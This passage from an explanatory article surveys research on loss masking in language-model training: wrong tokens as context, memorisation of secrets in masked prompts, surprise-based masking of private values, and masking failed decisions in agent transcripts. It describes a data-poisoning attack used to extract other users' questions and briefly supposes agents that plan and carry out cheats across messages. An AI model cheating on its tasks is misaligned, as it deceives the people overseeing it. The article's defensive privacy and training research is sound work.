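If predictable wrong words do much of their damage as context, masking their loss shouldn't help much. Yuan and colleagues checked this with two interventions, both using the exact position of every wrong token. One was an ordinary loss mask, and the other was their reliability flag, a learned signal that here marked each token as reliable or unreliable. When they tested the finished model, they marked every token as reliable.

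| Intervention | Damage recovered, GPT-2 | Damage recovered, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss mask | −13% | −0.3% |
| Reliability flag | 39% | 41% |
| Flag at random positions | −1% | – |

The mask recovered nothing and made the GPT-2 model slightly worse than leaving the errors alone, possibly because it removed about a tenth of all training targets without supplying the correct words. The flag recovered about 40%. Even a perfect flag only marks a word as wrong, so it can't restore the information the original word carried.

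The test covered only predictable errors. A larger share of the harm from random errors comes from their use as targets, so a mask might work better on them. Yuan and colleagues also didn't combine the mask with the flag.

Applying these results to harmful content requires an inference, because the experiments used corrupted text and measured general prediction loss. Unlike corrupted text, a hazardous instruction usually fits the text on both sides. In the four-set experiment, plausible words that fitted what followed did not cause the extra damage when they served as context. Reading the instruction probably makes the model better at predicting the rest of the article, which worries a developer who wants to keep the knowledge out. The −13% figure therefore does not measure how much hazardous knowledge gets past a mask. A flag could not replace a mask here, because the model would still learn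 to write the instruction.

### Secrets in masked prompts

Researchers can test this more directly with private information, by planting a secret in the training data and then trying to extract it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) found masking highly effective at stopping models from memorising chosen text, including email signatures whose positions they already knew. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by the same pair, *Loss Masking Under the Hood*, as evidence that the masked identity stays encoded in the model's internal activity. If so, a model's failure to write out a secret is weak evidence that it retains no trace of it.

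In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) studied how masked context affects memorisation when a model is fine-tuned on conversations with the loss computed only on the reply. They planted records that each paired a customer's details with a random code. The code was always in the reply, where the model trained on it. In some runs the masked prompt also contained the code, and in others the researchers redacted it from the prompt. They then tested whether the model could recall the code when the prompt didn't show it.

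They ranked the true code among all the candidates by the probability the model gave them, and converted its rank r into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(r)

With 10,000 possible four-digit codes, exposure is 13.29 when the true code ranks first. A model that had learned nothing about the codes would rank half of the true ones in the top 5,000, so its median exposure would be about 1. The table gives medians for a 20-billion-parameter language model sorting bank customers' queries and a 7-billion-parameter model working with screenshots. The second model had 20,000 candidates, so its maximum exposure was 14.29.

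| Code in the masked prompt | Bank queries | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 1.39 after 128 appearances |
| Redacted | 13.29 by 16 appearances | 14.29 by 4 appearances |

When the code was in the prompt, the models learned to copy it and memorised almost nothing. When the researchers put a different code in the prompt, the bank model copied the new one every time and the screenshot model 91% of the time. When the code was missing from the prompt, the models could lower the loss on the reply only by memorising the code. Codes disguised in the prompt, for example as binary, generally had intermediate exposure.

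When a classifier catches only some mentions of a secret, masking the loss on those tokens may be safer than removing them, although removal is the stronger action when the labels are complete. Suppose a password appears twice in a document and the classifier catches only the first mention. Removing that mention leaves the model to predict the second from memory, whereas with a loss mask the model can still see the first mention and copy it. The possible advantage of masking is an extrapolation, because Schwarzschild and colleagues studied only fine-tuning and synthetic codes.

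The measured exposure also varied considerably with the training schedule. With a constant learning rate, eight appearances in the first fifth of training gave the bank model a median exposure of 3.68, while eight in the last fifth gave the maximum. When the learning rate fell over time, early appearances gave the higher exposure, 8.76 compared with 1.32 for late ones. Adding other planted records also raised exposure. Low exposure in one such test therefore doesn't guarantee low exposure with other data or in another training run.

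### Secrets that appear only in the prompt

Every code in that study was also in a reply, so the study can't show what a model learns from a secret that appears only in masked text. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital records, where patients' names were in the inputs but not in the plans. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter.

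A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave 25 correct name completions before fine-tuning and 91 after, but they covered only 15 distinct names each time. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. These results are relevant to masking only if the training loss excluded the records, since developers can also train on the input as ordinary text.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) compared the two kinds of loss directly in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. In their experiments, an attacker contributed about 2% of the fine-tuning examples to make other users' questions easier to extract. The table shows the share of those questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word.

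| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Loss on questions and answers | Loss on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 0.51% | 6.48% | 1.70% |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 0.36% | 2.77% | 1.07% |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics and code | 0.34% | 1.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 8B, mathematics and code | 0.00% | 6.07% | 0.77% |

Masking the questions cut near-verbatim extraction by 61% to 87%, but was less effective at hiding their content. The attacker still recovered 1.3% to 2.9% of the questions in different words, compared with 0% to 1.3% from the models before fine-tuning. The models may have learned some of this content from the answers, since a worked solution often repeats the numbers and objects in the question. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested a different attack and found that masking the prompts made extraction infeasible.

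### Masking whatever surprises a public model

A mask needs to know where the secrets are, and developers rarely have a list. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, find them with a public language model that has never seen the private data. For a short window w of tokens, usually four, they calculate

surprise(w) = average over the tokens in w of [ −log p_ref(token | text before it) ]

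where p_ref is the probability under the public model. Windows above a threshold count as suspicious. In the main experiment, the method masks a token if four overlapping windows agree, then masks repeated copies of the same span elsewhere. The method needs no labels for the training data, but the researchers did use a small labelled set to choose the threshold.

Rho-1 would tend to skip the same tokens. A random password is about equally hard to predict for the reference model and the model in training, so its excess loss is close to zero.

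Tyagi and colleagues planted 100 private values in computer code, repeating each one 100 times. The values included usernames, folder paths, account numbers and recovery passwords. They fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on the code and pretrained a 124-million-parameter one. To extract a value, they gave the model roughly the first three-quarters of it and sampled 128 completions, counting an approximate match as a success.

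| Tokens masked | Values extracted, fine-tuning | Values extracted, pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 97% |
| Random, in equal numbers | 66–80% | above 90% |
| Surprising, middle threshold | 21% | 18% |
| Surprising, strictest threshold | 2.3% | 2% |

The method worked even though the pretrained models had already seen some of this code unmasked. In fine-tuning, the strictest threshold covered about 98% of the private tokens. The attack then recovered 9.3% of the account numbers but none of the recovery passwords. Account numbers made up a quarter of the values, so they explain essentially all of the 2.3% of values that the attack still recovered.

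Surprise Masking also worked on stylistic habits. Tyagi and colleagues gave each of ten invented programmers a quirk, such as ending every line with a semicolon. The fine-tuned model showed the relevant quirk on 23.6% of tasks without a mask, 1.3% with Surprise Masking, and 1% with a mask based on exact labels. A filter for personal information would miss such quirks because they don't look like personal information.

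The fine-tuned models lost little ability on tasks involving a new programming library, none of which the original model could solve, though the scores were too noisy to distinguish neighbouring thresholds. The goldfish loss also reduced extraction, but it substantially reduced coding ability. A trained privacy filter from OpenAI preserved ability but did little to stop extraction.

These results are more striking because Surprise Masking is a poor detector. When Tyagi and colleagues used it to find real-looking credentials in code, a character from a credential scored above an ordinary character 90% of the time, but the best threshold gave an F1 of only 0.47. On personal information in mixed text, F1 was 0.28. About 16% of the characters in that test were personal information, so flagging every character would have scored 0.27. A specialised classifier reached 0.79. False positives do less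 harm when the method is used to mask loss than when it is used to delete text, partly because a model would learn little from many of the surprising tokens anyway.

Surprise is also the wrong signal for much hazardous knowledge, because a public model was probably trained on the same virology papers as the model in training. The contents of those papers won't stand out, while a harmless new discovery might. The score was higher for dangerous medical advice than for the safer answer 89% of the time, but it was no better than chance at telling invented citations from real ones. Tyagi and colleagues give no formal privacy guarantee, and point out that a model could still learn a masked value through context or repeated exposure.

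### Masking whole messages in agent transcripts

Some developers fine-tune models on long transcripts of AI agents. An agent can reach a good result despite making bad decisions, and training on the full transcript teaches the model to imitate the bad decisions too. Deleting them would leave later messages referring to events missing from the transcript, so the natural choice is to keep them and mask their loss.

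Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, collected 350 transcripts in which agents trained other AI models. A language model divided each transcript into decisions, such as which data to use, and judged the reasoning, the choice and the execution of each. The label unit is therefore a decision, which often extends over several messages. The action unit is a message. If q(d) is 1 for a decision that passes and 0 for one that fails, the weight on message a is

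z(a) = product of q(d) over all decisions d linked to a

A single failed decision sets the weight of the entire message to zero, including any good content in it. Messages linked to no decision also get zero weight.

The mask covers much more than the errors. Zheng and colleagues rated 7.6% of the decisions as problematic, but the mask removed 24.5% of the tokens that the model would otherwise have trained on. More than half of the messages linked to any decision were linked to several. If a message is linked to three decisions and each independently has a 92.4% chance of passing, all three pass only 79% of the time.

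The researchers fine-tuned the model GLM-5.3 on the transcripts with several masks. They then gave it ten hours on one processor to improve a small model, and scored the small model on six tests of mathematics, science, writing, health advice and programming.

| Messages trained on | Share of tokens trained on | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 36.6 |
| All messages | 100% | 45.6 |
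| All except those with failed commands | 89.2% | 45.1 |
| Only those in steps judged important | 76.6% | 43.2 |
| Only those whose decisions all passed | 75.5% | 48.2 |

Discarding a quarter of the training signal raised the score by 2.6 points, so training on the bad decisions had hurt the score more than losing the good content did. The five-point lead over training on important steps doesn't show that decisions are the better unit, because the two masks also used different criteria, and an important step can still be a bad one.

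The failed decisions remain in the model's context, but this is less of a problem here than with Yuan and colleagues' wrong words, because the later messages in a transcript respond to what happened. The model can therefore learn how an agent notices and repairs a mistake. Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of mathematical reasoning by Ye and colleagues, in which masking wrong steps was unnecessary when the input marked them as wrong.

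Zheng and colleagues wanted more competent agents, but the same approach could apply to transcripts in which an agent cheats. Labelling whole decisions would help there, because an agent might plan a cheat in one message and carry it out in another that looks harmless when read alone. It is harder to judge how much the model could have learned from the good content in masked messages, because *RSI-Prime* has no version that masks only the sentences belonging to a failed decision.
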